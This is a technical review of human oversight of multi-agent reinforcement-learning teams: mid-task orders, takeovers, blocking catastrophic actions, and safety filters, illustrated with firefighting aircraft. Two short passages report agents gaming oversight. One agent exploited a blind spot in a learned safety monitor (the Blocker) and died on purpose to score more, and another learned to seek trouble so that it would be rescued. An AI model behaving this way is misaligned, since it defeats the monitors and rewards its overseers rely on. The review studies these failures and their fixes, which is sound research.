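In *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), people regrouped teams of agents that had learned to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. During training, the program groups the agents without human help, moving an agent to another group if it contributes less than its group's average. After training, the agents can request human help.

The program measures how much the agents' estimated values differ within and between groups. For example, two agents in a group with values of 8 and 2 have a variance of 9, while two with values of 5 have a variance of zero. The program asks for help when the combined figure exceeds the highest of the ten in its history. If the figure fluctuated at random, it would do this about once in eleven steps, so a request doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong.

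The person sees the agents' positions and health and suggests new groups. A critic network then estimates whether they would be better than the current ones, so that people without expertise can learn from the feedback.

The team won every game on all six maps with help, compared with 65.6% to 100% of games per map without it. The average gain was about 10 percentage points, and the largest came where five marines faced six. The agents asked for help on 2.6% of steps on one of the easiest maps and on about 20% where they were outnumbered by one. If an aircraft made a decision every five seconds, a 20% request rate would mean one request every 25 seconds on average.

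These results are probably better evidence about takeover than about regrouping. In the published procedure, the person chooses actions as well as groups, and the agents then carry out those actions. The procedure also calculates each agent's action values before it loads the grouping. Hu and colleagues note that people's strategies included moving healthy units forward and pulling weak ones back, which a person could do without changing any groups. The agents also wait until the person has finished, but aircraft over a fire can't stop in mid-air while someone tries out groupings.

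### Turning a sentence into orders

HIVE (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024, *Harnessing Language for Coordination*) lets one player command up to 2,000 units in a simulated battle. The player describes a strategy in plain language and can place labelled markers on the map. A language model then writes a step-by-step plan. Each step assigns groups of units a target position and one of five behaviours, and sets an objective that can trigger later steps. Each unit then follows its assigned behaviour based on what it can see nearby.

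The tests covered five abilities, such as guarding bridges and moving through forests unseen, with ten slightly different wordings of the strategy for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine language models, won 19 of 50 battles. It won 9 of the 10 battles in which it only had to send units along the player's markers, but only 10 of the other 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out shortly before publication, won 26 of 50, and newer models would probably do better.

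The models' sensitivity to wording may matter more to an operator than these scores. Changes as small as "top" for "north" or "long-distance units" for "archers" could produce drastically different plans. The player's strategy also contributed to the scores. When Anne and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to devise its own strategy, it won no battles in two tests where it had previously won two and four out of ten.

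HIVE tests whether a model can translate a strategy into a plan, but not whether an operator can redirect a learned team. The units followed handwritten rules, and the strategies came from prewritten prompts instead of live players. Each battle had a single plan because most of the models took several seconds to write one and a typical battle lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) let language models direct ten simulated drones throughout a mission. The model reads the drones' positions and status, sends commands such as "take off" or "go to this point", checks the results and continues. Conventional autopilots fly the drones, and the person gives only the opening instruction. Six models each attempted every mission ten times. The table shows the success rates of the four larger or more successful models.

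| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 70% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Form a star | 50% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 50% | 30% |

The two coverage missions had different standards for success. With the planning tool, every drone had to reach its assigned position and all of them had to land safely. Without it, only one drone had to take off and land inside the area. GPT-5.2's 100% success rate without the tool therefore doesn't show that it covered the area well. With the tool, it often got the drones into position but failed to land them all and switch them off.

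In the irrigation mission, the model had to water the field if it was too dry or too hot. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended not to water when the field needed it. The star formation was deliberately difficult because the program sent drones to distant positions, making their paths likely to cross. GPT-5.2 had three collisions across its ten runs and GLM had two.

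These models date from late 2025 or earlier. The variation between them suggests that an operator can't assume a capable general model will dispatch reliably. A more specialised system, *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission. Its drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, but its developers have not yet tested it with human operators or real drones.

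### When the order changes halfway

A policy that can follow every order given at the start of a task may fail to follow a new one given partway through. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ReSteer* with three large policies for a single robot arm. Each succeeded more than 90% of the time on ten simulated tasks, but when the instruction changed partway through a task, their average success rates on the new task were 25%, 30% and 40%. Success rates were generally lower when the change came later in the task.

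The likely cause is that people usually record each training demonstration under a single instruction. If an arm halfway to the oven always goes on to close it, the network can predict the next movement from the camera image alone and doesn't need to learn to use the instruction. Aircraft policies could develop the same fault. If every training flight over the lake is heading to the northern fire, the policy may continue north even after the operator orders it south. Picking a new z for each flight doesn't prevent this, because z still never changes during a flight.

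Chen, Tian and colleagues measure how much the policy depends on the instruction in a given state s:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L),

where A is the action, L is the instruction and H is uncertainty, which can be measured in bits. Suppose there are two equally likely instructions. If the arm always goes left under one and right under the other, its action is uncertain by one bit until the instruction is known, and by zero bits afterwards. The measure is therefore 1. If the arm goes left under both, the measure is 0, so changing the instruction has no effect in that state. A high value isn't enough for success, because the policy could respond to a new order by doing the wrong thing. But across the policies they tested, the measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a change of order.

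One remedy is to add changes of instruction to the training data. The program finds states where the instruction has little effect, generates short movements from those states into the new task, and trains the policy on them. In simulation, the policy then also trains on its own successful switches. This raised the success rate after a change of instruction by about 10 percentage points.

On a real robot arm in a kitchen, the original policy completed 7% of switches. Ordinary fine-tuning on four kitchen tasks raised this to 33%, and adding the switching data raised it to 73%. But the original policy always succeeded in switching from closing the oven to putting a bowl on a shelf, and the fine-tuned policy never did. With the switching data, it succeeded 80% of the time. The results for individual switches are all multiples of 20%, so they may be based on as few as five attempts each. Even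 so, engineers who specialise a policy for its main tasks should check whether it still responds to new orders.

The range of instructions also matters. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used other AI models to expand about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands. These included movements such as "move left", steps such as "reach for the carrot", and points in the camera image. A person then watched a real robot arm trained on these commands and gave it new ones when necessary, at least two seconds apart. The arm succeeded on nearly 100% of attempts.

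The arm did worst when the person could use only ordinary task descriptions. Pointing worked best when the policy didn't recognise an object by name. A firefighting operator might do better by marking an unfamiliar building on a map than by naming it. But the person in this experiment watched a single arm and could correct it every few seconds, which would be much harder with a whole team.

### How often should the orders change?

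Even a responsive team needs time to act on a new order. Suppose the aircraft normally cover 90% of the fire front, but each new order lowers coverage to 60% for 20 seconds while they move. If the operator sends an order every T seconds, where T is at least 20, average coverage is

(20 × 60 + (T − 20) × 90) / T = 90 − 600/T.

The average is 70% with an order every 30 seconds and 85% with an order every 120 seconds. If orders come more often than every 20 seconds, the team never gets back to 90%, even if each order is sensible.

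Waiting also reduces coverage, because the fire moves. Suppose coverage falls by 0.1 percentage points for each second since the last order, and a new order resets this loss. The average loss from outdated orders is then 0.05 × T percentage points.

| Time between orders | Average coverage if the fire stays put | Average coverage if the fire moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 60% | 59% |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 68.5% |
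| 60 seconds | 80% | 77% |
| 120 seconds | 85% | 79% |
| 300 seconds | 88% | 73% |
| 600 seconds | 89% | 59% |

The best interval between orders for the moving fire is about 110 seconds. Sending an order every 10 minutes works as badly as sending one every 20 seconds. These figures are invented, but engineers could measure the real ones by changing orders in a simulator.

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) tested four ways of organising teams of language-model agents, all using GPT-4o, to fight simulated wildfires without human operators. When the fire crossed a planned boundary, most agents kept to the old plan and often died in the fire. On tasks that required them to adapt their plans, the teams scored between 0.09 and 0.24, where 1 is the best possible score. In one containment task, all four did worse than a team that did nothing and so avoided the penalty for losing agents.

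Control engineers have a related idea called dwell time. A switched system changes between several control rules, or modes. Even if each mode is stable by itself, switching rapidly between them can make the system unstable. A minimum dwell time prevents this by keeping the system in each mode long enough to settle.

The calculation uses the energy measure described earlier, which falls as a stable system approaches its target. Suppose the measure halves every 10 seconds within a mode, but a switch can multiply it by up to 4. With a switch every 10 seconds, the measure can double from one switch to the next, so the motion may grow without limit. With a switch every 30 seconds, the measure at least halves each time. The minimum dwell time is 20 seconds, because the system takes that long to undo a fourfold increase. In general, if a switch multiplies the measure by at most μ and the measure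 then falls at an exponential rate λ, the time between switches must be greater than ln(μ)/λ.

This result is harder to apply to a change of goal because the standard version assumes that every mode has the same target. Each order that moves the target gives the aircraft a new error. Waiting long enough between orders can keep the errors bounded, but they won't shrink to zero while the orders keep changing. The result also requires values of μ and λ, which engineers rarely know for a neural-network policy. They could estimate them in simulation, but 20 possible orders give 380 possible switches between them, and the team could be in many different positions at each switch.

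A fixed minimum wait would be dangerous if it delayed an emergency order. A variant called average dwell time allows a few orders in quick succession as long as orders are rare enough over a longer period. The two-second wait between commands to the robot arm was meant to stop the person from controlling every movement, not to prove stability.

The effect of frequent intervention also depends on its quality. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a team of five language-model agents that answered questions by searching for information and handing work to one another. Another language model, rather than a person, supervised the team. It had access to the goal and the handovers, and could add a note or send work back.

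Without a supervisor, the team scored 42.5 out of 100 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. An untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the number of agent turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1. When the untrained supervisor intervened about once every four agent turns, the score fell by 1.04 points. Shen and colleagues then trained the supervisor by comparing outcomes with and without its interventions from the same point in a task. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points when it intervened at every handover.

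Most of this gain came on questions that required several facts. The team did slightly worse with a supervisor than without one on two of the three sets of simpler questions. An operator may likewise do more harm than good by correcting a team that is already doing well. A simulator could help operators practise as the supervisor did, by replaying the same moment with and without an order.

### Ambiguous and mistranslated orders

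"Go to the fire by the lake" is ambiguous if there are two fires by the lake. If each of two aircraft has its own translator, and each translator picks a fire at random, the aircraft go to different fires half the time. This could be dangerous if one of the fires needs both aircraft. Translating the order once and sending both aircraft the same coordinates would keep them together, but a mistake would then send both to the wrong fire.

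A model can mistranslate a clear order, for example by omitting the word "not" from "do not drop water near the school". Repeating the operator's sentence back wouldn't reveal the mistake. The operator needs to see the translated order, such as the chosen targets and routes on a map, before the aircraft carry it out.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of confirmation. Three simulated drones had to map a disaster area, look for survivors and relay communications. A language model turned the operator's instructions into a plan and executable code. The operator could read a summary, the model's reasoning and the code, and then approve the plan or ask for changes. Ten operators, including three novices, each used four methods in ten scenes, for 400 trials in total.

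| Method | Missions completed | Average mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators write the code themselves | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Language model without rescue knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Full planner, without confirmation | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full planner, with confirmation | 94% | 463 seconds |

Confirmation cut failures from 38% to 6%. It added an average of 76 seconds, though failed missions ending early may explain part of this difference. The advantage over handwritten code was much smaller and could be due to chance. Writing code during a rescue is also demanding, so the time saved might be much less compared with using a good map display.

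Some of the benefit probably came from what the operators knew rather than from their ability to spot mistranslations. Half of the failures without confirmation were flights into dangerous wind zones that appeared at random after the first minute. Ji and colleagues describe an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the planner to avoid the northwest. The planner couldn't have derived this from the original instruction. Even with confirmation, 6% of the approved missions failed.

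### Orders the team can't carry out

Robots can also check an order themselves. In *HMCF*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each robot its own language model that uses information about the robot's abilities to check whether it can do its assigned task. A central model reassigns tasks that a robot rejects. If the two models disagree, the system prompts a person, who can answer only "yes" or "no".

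The tests covered 50 simulated household and workplace tasks, with ten runs of each. The success rate was 76.6% without the robots' checks or the person's help, 88.2% with the checks alone, and about 92% with both, so most of the gain came from the checks. The person was an expert who always answered correctly, so a tired or less experienced operator might add less.

This kind of check can catch an order for a wheeled robot to climb stairs, because the robot's manual would show that it can't. It may miss an order that the machine can physically carry out but that its policy wasn't trained on. For numerical instructions, a simple program can reject anything outside the training range, such as a target 25 km away. Sentences and combinations of roles are harder to check, because no obvious boundary separates familiar ones from unfamiliar ones. The operator may have to break an unfamiliar order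 into familiar steps, such as flying to an intermediate point and then to the target.

### Orders that arrive at different times

Suppose the two aircraft in the passing game have learned to keep to whichever side the operator orders. The operator changes the order from right to left, but one aircraft receives the new order 10 seconds after the other. If they meet during those 10 seconds, each follows the latest order it has received, so they choose different sides and lose 100.

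The operator can reduce this risk by sending the order in advance with a start time, so that both aircraft switch together. Each aircraft can also acknowledge the order, and the operator can cancel it if an acknowledgement is missing. But the cancellation might not arrive either. Over an unreliable link, no fixed number of messages can make each aircraft certain that the other will switch. Li, Wu and colleagues assume continuous and stable communication between the robots, but smoke, terrain or damaged equipment could interrupt it during a disaster.

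The policy itself therefore needs some tolerance for mixed orders. Designers could train it on flights where an order reaches some aircraft late or not at all, and penalise dangerous passes in those flights as in any others. The aircraft could then learn to give each other more room when a teammate seems to be following a different order.

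## What happens when a person takes over an agent's actions?

If a policy doesn't carry out an order, the operator can take over. For example, an operator can steer an aircraft that keeps heading for a ridge after being told to turn. The takeover switch described earlier, written here as *I*, is 1 while the aircraft executes the operator's actions and 0 while it executes the policy's. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for a self-driving car. In a team, each aircraft has its own switch, so an operator can fly one and leave the others to their policies.

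The rule describes only the immediate effect. If the policy is frozen, the takeover saves the aircraft, but the policy will make the same mistake the next time it approaches the ridge. If the policy is still learning, the takeover also becomes training data. What the policy learns then depends on whether the learning program copies the operator's turn, penalises the approach to the ridge, or records the turn as if the policy had chosen it.

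These two effects are easy to confuse, since a team can score well just because a person is flying part of the time. Researchers have to test the policy with takeovers switched off to find out what it has learned.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

Early work on takeover tried to let agents learn by trial and error without making disastrous mistakes. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) placed the person between the agent and its environment. If the agent tries to step into a lava pit, the person blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a large penalty. The agent gets no signal that anyone intervened. Their experiments used programs in place of people.

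The person doesn't need perfect knowledge to decide which actions to block. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β, and they block only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best one. They will never block the best action, and no action they allow will be more than 4β worse than it. If the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, every allowed action is within 20 points of the best. Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the loss in the whole return, but their proof covers only a single action. An agent that made a 20-point mistake at every step could lose up to 20/(1 − γ) points, or 400 when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

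In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried blocking with real people, two of the researchers. For the first four and a half hours of training, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalised the agent for trying them. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person.

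Catastrophes were easy to recognise in Pong and Space Invaders, and none occurred. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but not to zero. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the level.

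The larger problem was human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days. They estimate at least a year for a harder game, in which an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the places where it could fall. Human oversight therefore yields fewer examples per hour as the agent becomes safer. Later methods try to learn more from each correction or to reduce how long a person has to watch.

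### How good are people's corrections?

An agent can learn from a correction by imitating it, as in HG-DAgger (2019), but this requires the person to act well. RLIF (2024) instead penalises the agent's last action before the takeover. It assumes that people step in when something has gone wrong, so they must take over at the right time. Two studies from 2026 measured how well people act and how well they time their takeovers. These studies, like the methods in the rest of this part, concern single agents, not teams.

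In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. People tended to step in when the arm had stopped making progress, not in response to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* compared their corrections with the actions of a well-trained reference policy. On average, a corrective action led to a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

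Some of a person's corrections may be reasonable steps in a different strategy from the policy's. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the policy has learned to grasp it from the right. Either grasp works, but a policy that imitates some of each can learn a poor mixture of the two.

People are also inconsistent about when they take over. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at its task. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second, and for one operator, 13% differed by over 3.3 seconds. If a robot acts ten times a second, a penalty that arrives 3.3 seconds late is 33 actions away from the mistake. With γ at 0.95, only about 18% of the penalty reaches the mistake, while a harmless action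 just before the takeover receives all of it.

Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty but allow for this inconsistency. Their method, GAINS, estimates the range of returns that could follow each action, not just the average. It then compares several actions and favours the one with the highest returns at the low end of its range. In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and trained programs supplied the corrections. GAINS arranged boxes successfully in 94% of attempts, well ahead of RLIF and the other methods tested. On two simpler tasks, a method that relied more on imitation did about as well and learned faster, probably because the programs' corrections were reliable. When people corrected real robot arms, GAINS reached over 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug within an hour of training.

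Teegavarapu and colleagues give the agent a bonus for the person's actions, so that it explores similar actions without having to copy them exactly. They found that with a simple bonus, the agent can learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. For example, if the bonus is 5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a mistake leads to a takeover at the next step, the bonus raises the mistake's estimated value by 4.5. Their method prevents this with two critics. One adds the bonus to the value of the person's own action, while the other estimates all later rewards without any bonus, so the bonus doesn't spread back to the mistake.

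In a further 48 runs with four participants and a simulated arm, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. On a real two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. But imitation was competitive in simulation when the corrections came from a program that always succeeded at the task, so the right method depends partly on who makes the corrections.

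### Learning when to ask for help

Constantly watching agents is tiring, and it's harder to stay attentive when there are more of them. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, describes AGSA, a method in which a second learned program, the gate, decides when to request a takeover. The person says whether the request was justified, takes control for a few steps, and then judges whether this takeover went better than the previous one. These judgements train the gate. The driving policy doesn't learn from the person's actions. It receives a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for every other step it takes.

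College students with little or no experience of the driving simulator tested AGSA, with random control delays added to make their corrections worse. They were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, whereas RLIF and another method needed someone to watch all 20,000. When the trained policies drove alone on new roads, AGSA's completed 40% of drives and RLIF's 19%.

AGSA's policy also had more safety violations per drive than RLIF's (5.8 compared with 3.9), possibly because it drove further before failing. Its violations per unit of return were about the same as RLIF's. AGSA therefore produced a more capable driver with less supervision, but not a safe one. Xue and colleagues note that they considered only one person and one learning agent. With several agents, two gates could trigger requests for the same person at once.

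### Overriding three firefighting aircraft

In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2026) tested takeover on a team of three simulated aircraft that shared a policy and fought a wildfire on an island. Each aircraft received a small image from a downward-facing camera and eight numbers, including its position and whether the nearest tree was burning. It could steer and drop water. The reward strongly favoured putting out burning trees, with a penalty of 100 for leaving the map.

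During training, new orders could arrive every 200 steps. In the rule-based version, the order was always to go to the nearest fire. In the free-form version, a language model standing in for a human commander wrote a strategy for putting out all the fires. In both versions, a language model translated the instructions into destinations on a three-by-three grid, and a simple program steered the aircraft there, overriding their policy. The overrides typically lasted about 120 of every 200 steps, and the policy flew the aircraft for the rest.

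Each condition had ten training runs. The language models were small ones, Pharia-1 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

| Orders during training | Language model | Mean reward per episode | Reward for putting out trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | Pharia-1 | 438 | 13.8 |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 | 376 | 15.8 |
| Free-form | Pharia-1 | 372 | 5.9 |
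| Free-form | Llama 3.1 | 331 | 6.7 |

Every kind of order raised both scores. The simple rule did better than the free-form strategies, which may be due to the small models' limitations. For example, one of Pharia-1's strategies sends the three aircraft to three different fires, although each published sample situation contains only one. A newer model or a competent person would probably write better orders.

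With rule-based orders from Pharia-1, the mean reward rose by 199 points, but the reward for putting out trees rose by only about 13. If both use the same scale, most of the gain came from something other than putting out trees. The overrides may have raised the reward by keeping aircraft from leaving the map, since the program always steered them towards a destination on it.

The results also appear to come from training episodes in which the overrides were active. If so, the scores combine the policy's flying with that of the program, which controlled the aircraft about 60% of the time. The orders helped the combined system, but these figures don't show how well the policy would fly alone. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the learning agent alone, and Zhang and colleagues count any real-robot episode that needed human help as a failure.

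Siedler and Gemp chose the 200-step interval by trial. More frequent overrides made the aircraft's behaviour unstable, while less frequent ones slowed the team's response to changes in the fire. They don't give figures for the other intervals, and the best interval for another team could be quite different. In a separate test with up to six aircraft, rule-based orders continued to help, and their relative advantage grew with team size.

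No people took part in the firefighting experiment. Its orders arrived on a schedule, whereas the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study stepped in when progress stalled. In that study, the choice of stand-in for a human also changed which learning method performed best. The firefighting experiment is therefore evidence that regular orders can help a team during training, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a human operator.

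### Does learning stay on-policy?

Siedler and Gemp trained the aircraft with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm, which means it improves a policy using actions sampled from that same policy. They state that learning remains fully on-policy even though overrides go into the training data as ordinary steps, but this can't be true of the overridden steps, because the policy didn't choose those actions.

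Suppose the policy turns left in some situation with probability 0.01. In 1,000 visits, it would turn left about 10 times. If an override always turns the aircraft left, the data contain 1,000 left turns. PPO adds up the evidence from every recorded step, so left turns now have 100 times the weight they would have if the policy had been flying. (Steering in the experiment is continuous, so the actual calculation uses probability densities, but the problem is the same.)

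PPO has a way to account for differences between policies, but it depends on what the program logs. The algorithm multiplies the evidence from each action by

r = (probability under the policy being trained) / (probability logged when the action was taken).

If the program logs the policy's own probability, r starts at 0.01/0.01 = 1, and PPO treats the override as an ordinary sample. The override always happened, so the true probability of the executed action was 1. Logging that value gives r = 0.01, which is the right weight for a single action but nearly eliminates the override's influence. The aircraft's later position also depends on all the earlier overrides, and correcting for 120 of them in a row, each with a ratio of 0.01, would give a weight of 10⁻²⁴⁰. The published procedure stores the override as the aircraft's action but doesn't specify which probability to log with it.

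Training can still work. An override that leads to a better result than expected becomes more likely, and one that leads to a worse result becomes less likely, so the policy doesn't learn to copy every override. PPO also limits each update. With the setting used here, its objective gives no further benefit for raising an action's probability once it has risen by a fifth, for example from 0.01 to 0.012. This reduces the effect of any one batch of overrides, but the overrides are still not samples from the policy.

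The critic may learn the value of flying *with* overrides. If an aircraft often heads for the edge of the map and an override always turns it back, the critic will learn to treat the approach to the edge as harmless. The override also replaces the policy's own choice to continue, so that choice never reaches the training data. The aircraft could then start leaving the map when the overrides stop. Huang and colleagues describe takeover data as "highly off-policy" and use a learning method designed for data from another source. AGSA, GAINS and Q-OIL also use off-policy learning.

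### Handing control back

A takeover can leave the aircraft in a situation its policy was not trained on. Suppose an operator flies low into a narrow valley to drop water beside a house, then releases the controls. If the policy was trained only on flights far above the ridges, there is no reason to expect it to fly well in the valley. Before handing back control, the operator may need to climb back to a height and heading that the training covered.

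Results from AGSA suggest that longer takeovers can also interfere with learning. In simulated tests where programs stood in for people, extending each takeover from 4 steps to 10 reduced the average score from 94 to 31 for a hopping robot and from 118 to 64 for a walking one. A third robot's score fell by only about 7 points. Xue and colleagues think that longer takeovers make the training situations less like those the agent would reach on its own, and that poor control can end an episode early.

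Some policies recover from unfamiliar positions better than others. Zhang and colleagues disturbed simulated robots for 2 to 10 steps, then let the policies continue. GAINS recovered in 80% of trials on average. A method that relied more on imitation did well on the two simpler tasks but much worse on the two harder ones. These tests resemble a handover, although a disturbance of a few steps is milder than several minutes of human flying.

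The change of control can also be abrupt. If the operator is steering 20 degrees left when control passes to the policy, and the policy steers 20 degrees right, the command jumps by 40 degrees. An engineer could smooth this by lowering I gradually from 1 to 0, but a blend of two good actions can be a bad one. If the operator was going to pass a peak on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, the aircraft would fly straight at the peak when I = 0.5. It is safer to delay the handover until the operator and the policy would take roughly the same action.

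Someone also has to decide when the policy no longer needs help. *UniIntervene++* tests this during training by giving the policy short periods without assistance. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The unassisted periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a dangerous deviation. On five tasks with one real robot arm, the system succeeded in 90% of attempts with human intervention in 0.8% of cases, compared with 84% success and 54% intervention for a method that relied on a human operator. Programs supplied most of the remaining help. For agents flying over a burning town, engineers would have to run such trials in a simulator or at a safe height.

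A policy that passes a safety test may not stay safe if it keeps learning. Saunders and colleagues found that after an agent had mastered Pong with a Blocker, it still attempted a catastrophic action about 1.2 times per 100 episodes. They attribute this to the agent gradually forgetting a penalty it rarely encounters. The rate fell to 0.3 per 100 when they turned learning off, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. Freezing the policy before withdrawing supervision therefore seems prudent, at least if the environment isn't changing.

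### How teammates respond

Teammates may respond badly to a takeover because they learned to work with the policy, not the person who replaced it. If the teammates' policies are frozen, a takeover can disrupt the team in the same way as editing the weights of one aircraft's policy.

The firefighting experiment doesn't test this, because the orders covered the whole team and all three aircraft shared one policy. Neither does *HARP*, because its agents waited for the person to finish. Huang and colleagues do consider the vehicles around the one a person takes over. Their program predicts how much each of the car's actions would slow the traffic behind it and penalises the car for disruption. But the drivers behind follow a fixed formula for keeping their distance, so they have no learned behaviour that a takeover could disrupt.

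If the teammates are still learning, they adapt to a mixture of the person's actions and the policy's. Suppose an operator steers one aircraft left in 60% of meetings, while its own policy always keeps right. As in the passing game, this is frequent enough that the other aircraft does better on the left, so it learns to switch. Unless the first aircraft has also learned to keep left, it goes back to the right every time once the operator stops intervening, and the pair loses 100 at every meeting.

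One possible remedy is to include each aircraft's switch I in its teammates' observations. If the operator always goes left and the policy always goes right, the other aircraft could then learn to go left when I is 1 and right when I is 0, and gain 10 at every meeting. Training would need to cover both cases, including changes of control shortly before two aircraft pass. The signal would help less if the operator's choices varied, because knowing that a person is flying doesn't reveal which way they will turn.

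## How can safety limits hold whatever the operator orders?

A mistaken takeover, a bad edit or an unwise order can make an aircraft do something dangerous. A safety filter guards against all three because every action passes through it just before reaching the motors, whether the policy or a person chose it. Because the filter is outside the network, retraining or editing the policy doesn't change it. Activation edits can also reduce collisions, but the experiments with them gave no guarantee of safety.

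### Picking the nearest permitted action

Most filters for moving machines use a control barrier function, h, which the program calculates from the state. Designers choose it so that h is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it nears zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a team that starts in a safe state stays in one.

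Suppose two drones hover 3 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. Then h is the distance minus 1, or 2 m. If α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 2 m/s, so the drones may close at 2 m/s in total. An operator orders each to advance on the other at 2 m/s, which would close the gap at 4 m/s. The filter finds the permitted speeds u₁ and u₂ nearest to the order:

minimise (u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − 2)², subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2.

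The result is a speed of 1 m/s for each drone. By the time the drones are 2 m apart, their combined closing speed is limited to 1 m/s, and the distance approaches 1 m without reaching it. An order to move apart passes unchanged. A larger α interferes less with orders but makes the drones brake later. With α at 2, the original order would pass unchanged at 3 m.

This calculation assumes that drones can change speed instantly. A drone that can slow by only 0.4 m/s every second needs 1.25 m to stop from 1 m/s. With that limit, the two drones would end up half a metre apart, even though the filter approved their starting speeds.

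*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes a filter that predicts what would happen if every vehicle carried out its proposed action for a tenth of a second and then braked to a standstill along its route. The filter accepts the action only if the whole predicted path stays within the limits, so at least one action, braking, is always permitted at the next step.

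### One filter for the team or one for each agent

A central filter collects every agent's proposed action and solves one problem for the whole team. It has a limit for each pair of agents, so three agents need 3 limits and twenty need 190. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that filtering took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available. Xu and colleagues' central filter was too slow to run in real time with 20 or more vehicles, while separate filters on each vehicle averaged 8 milliseconds with 50 vehicles.

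Separate filters have to divide the allowance. An equal split lets each drone in the example advance at up to 1 m/s. If the operator orders one drone forward at 2 m/s and tells the other to hover, a central filter would accept this, but the equal split would needlessly slow the first drone to 1 m/s. Xu and colleagues reduce this waste by giving a larger share to the vehicle that is approaching the other. Both vehicles calculate the shares from the same broadcast positions, speeds and routes, so they don't need to negotiate.

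If the other drone might not cooperate, the filter has to allow for the worst case. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives one version of its filter for when the other drone cooperates and another for when it might not. In the example, a drone that can fly at 2 m/s could use the entire allowance alone, so a worst-case filter would not let its neighbour advance at all.

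### Shields built from logical rules

A shield enforces rules about events, such as "never enter the valley while another aircraft is there". Before operation, a program uses a finite model of the environment to find which actions in each situation could make a violation unavoidable. The shield then blocks those actions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that shielding can improve safety while preserving or improving task performance.

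Suppose the valley has room for only one aircraft. A central shield can let either aircraft in while keeping the other out. Separate shields that can't communicate have to keep both out, because each must guard against the other aircraft entering at the same time, so neither aircraft can fight the fire in the valley.

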